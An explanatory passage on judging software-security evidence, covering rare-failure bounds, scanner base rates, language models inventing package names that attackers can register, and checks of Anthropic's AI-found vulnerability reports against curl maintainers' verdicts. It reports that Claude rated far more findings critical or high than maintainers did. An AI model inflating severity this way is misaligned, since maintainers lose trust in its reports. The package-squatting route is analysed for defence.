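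By the rule of three, a million tests without a crash put the crash rate below 3 in a million. This limit is much lower than the 4 in 100,000 from 40 singletons because most new behaviours are harmless. The rule of three is therefore better for putting a limit on the rate of a known kind of failure, while the singletons show how often testing still reveals new behaviour.

The rule also applies to human review. If a reviewer checks 300 functions picked at random from a program with 10,000 and finds no flaw, probably fewer than 1% of the functions are flawed, which could still mean almost 100 of them. If the reviewer notices only half of all flaws, the limit doubles to 2%.

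### Attackers don't pick inputs at random

A low failure rate in random tests is weak evidence that a program is secure against an attacker, who looks for the inputs that fail. Suppose a program gives full access to anyone who sends one particular 8-byte code. A random 8-byte input has a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion of matching it, so even trillions of tests would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds the code by reading the program can get in every time.

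The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than five million automated tests had missed. If those tests had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 0.6 in a million. Even if that bound had been correct, an attacker could still have exploited the flaw.

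Human review has similar limits. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that billions of people use indirectly every day. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he writes that few other projects have had as much scrutiny. Yet in about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 flaws in curl that received CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. In his weekly report of 16 October 2026, Stenberg noted that one release that month came with 24 newly published vulnerabilities.

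A developer can still make a useful claim about a program that has passed its tests if they specify the tests. Others can check a claim like "Ten million inputs, generated from these files, caused no memory errors in version 3.2", but not one like "Version 3.2 is secure".

### Why most alarms about rare flaws are false

Reports of rare flaws raise the same problem as the clerk's ticks for house fires. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones, and 1% of functions are flawed. Among 10,000 functions:

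| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged functions are flawed, so a flag is correct about 16% of the time. A pass is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 functions that pass are flawed, but each function already had a 99% chance of being sound before the scan.

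Catching more flaws would barely help, because even a scanner that flagged every flawed function would be right in only 17% of its alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that to 91%. If the scanner's makers tested the original detector on a collection in which half of the functions were flawed, 95% of its alarms would be right. A scanner that reported 95% confidence in each alarm on the basis of that test would be badly overconfident on code where flaws are rarer.

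### Invented software packages

Language models can introduce security problems by recommending software that doesn't exist. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's instructions will then install that code.

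In a study published in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented, with 205,474 different false names. Many of the names came up again when the researchers repeated a question. Repeated names are more useful to an attacker, who can ask the model the same questions and register the false names that recur.

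The rate at which models invent packages varies greatly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including several with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The highest rate was 63.1%, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters recommending Rust packages. Across all programming languages tested, 48% of that model's recommendations (48,330 of 100,896) were for invented packages. Models this small know far less than the leading chatbots, so these figures don't show how often those chatbots invent packages.

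Models make few errors with common packages, just as they do with famous people's birthdays. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from real chatbot conversations and found that none of the package names that appeared in hundreds of code samples were invented. Of 606 JavaScript packages, 21 didn't exist, and 13 of those appeared only once. In a smaller set of answers from newer models, all 21 invented JavaScript packages appeared only once.

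This is compatible with the finding that invented names recur, because the two kinds of repetition differ. A model that gives the same name each time it answers one question may be repeating one mistake, while a name that appears in hundreds of unrelated programs probably comes from many separate mentions in the training text.

A program can check package names without relying on the model's confidence by looking up each one in the registry before installing anything. But this lookup fails once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the package then exists. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it isn't in the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. This definition suggests also checking the registration date. Without searching, a model can't have learned about a package registered after its cutoff, so a later date is a warning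 sign.

### Who carried out an attack

Threat intelligence is the work of gathering evidence about attackers, such as which group broke into a company and what methods it used. Language models could help analysts read the many reports on the subject. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 threat reports. They measured how accurate and consistent the models' answers were, and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

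The models didn't perform well enough on reports of realistic length, and they were inconsistent and overconfident. Giving them a few worked examples or fine-tuning them helped only partly. Newer models may do better, but the researchers also point out that the field has few labelled examples for measuring or correcting overconfidence, whichever model is used.

A claim about who carried out an attack is also harder to check than a claim that a software package exists, because no registry lists the culprits and attackers have reasons to leave misleading clues. An analyst who uses a model to summarise reports of attacks should track where each claim originated, because five companies that name the same group may all rely on one company's analysis.

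### What happens when people check AI-found flaws

AI systems now report software flaws in large numbers, and the public results show how much the share that is "real" depends on who checks them and what counts. The largest public record comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. It sends some of the findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one. On 2 November 2026, its findings stood as follows:

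| Status | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firms confirmed the finding | 6,009 | 16% |
| Outside firms reviewed but did not confirm it | 367 | 1% |
| No outside review | 31,590 | 83% |
| Total | 37,966 | 100% |

Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 of the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed). The rate doesn't cover the 83% of findings that they didn't review. The share of all findings that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false, to 99%, if they are all real. The reviewed findings also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious.

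The definition is also broad. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the firms considered a finding real, not how many new problems the maintainers learned about.

The rate has risen since August, but better findings may not be the only reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 4,576 confirmed out of 5,008 reviewed, or 91.4%. Since then, the number confirmed has risen by 1,433 but the number reviewed by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count.

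The security company VulnCheck is sceptical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, but 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck thinks the duplicates show that other people find the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. However, Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, while findings that repeat a known issue are marked as withdrawn.

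KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German trade site that runs its own AI scanner, compares VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and finds a better record. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 findings that had reached them (12%), whether or not they had replied to the report. In May, they had released fixes for 97 of 1,596 (6%), according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). Fixes take time, so neither percentage shows how many of the reports were wrong.

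Claude's severity ratings have been less reliable than its findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Because Claude rated so many findings this highly, its ratings give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first.

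### One project's verdicts

The curl project offers a closer look, because its maintainers publish their verdicts. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends AI-written reports to projects that ask for them, before any person has reviewed them, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes. On 5 November, curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

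| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. Readers who see a "confirmed" rate therefore need to know whether the checkers confirmed a bug or a vulnerability. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

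These results are much better than the reputation of AI-written reports might suggest. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls such reports "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. But assessing a report can take from hours to several days and usually involves several people, as he explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By October 2026, the main maintainers were so overloaded that the project began asking for low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help check them, he writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

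### What a working reproduction proves

A reproduction, or proof of concept, is an input or short program that triggers a reported security flaw. Anyone with the same version of the software can run it, so its value doesn't depend on how confident the reporter sounds.

In the earlier example, 95 of the 590 alarms were right. Suppose the scanner can produce a working reproduction for 80% of the real flaws and, through some error in the test, for 0.1% of the false alarms. About 76 real flaws and 0.5 false ones would pass, so an alarm with a reproduction would be right more than 99% of the time. Of the roughly 514 alarms without one, 19, or about 4%, would still be real flaws. A missing reproduction is therefore a reason to give a report lower priority, but it doesn't prove the report wrong.

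A reproduction can show how a program behaves without showing that the behaviour is a vulnerability. Anthropic's reports to curl came with reproductions, but the maintainers judged that most of the problems were not vulnerabilities. An input may crash a program without giving an attacker anything useful, or the crash may require a setup that no real user has. The fix proposed in the one completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Someone who knows the software still has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake and whether an attacker could exploit it.

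Someone who finds a security flaw sometimes can't publish a reproduction until a fix is ready, because attackers could use it. In these cases, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the report's details and its proof of concept. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but until the details are public, the hash provides no evidence that the flaw is real.

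After a fix, developers can run the reproduction again. If the program now handles the input correctly, that particular attack no longer works, but a slightly different input might still succeed, and finding out requires more testing. Developers can also keep the reproduction as a permanent test so that the same flaw can't return unnoticed.
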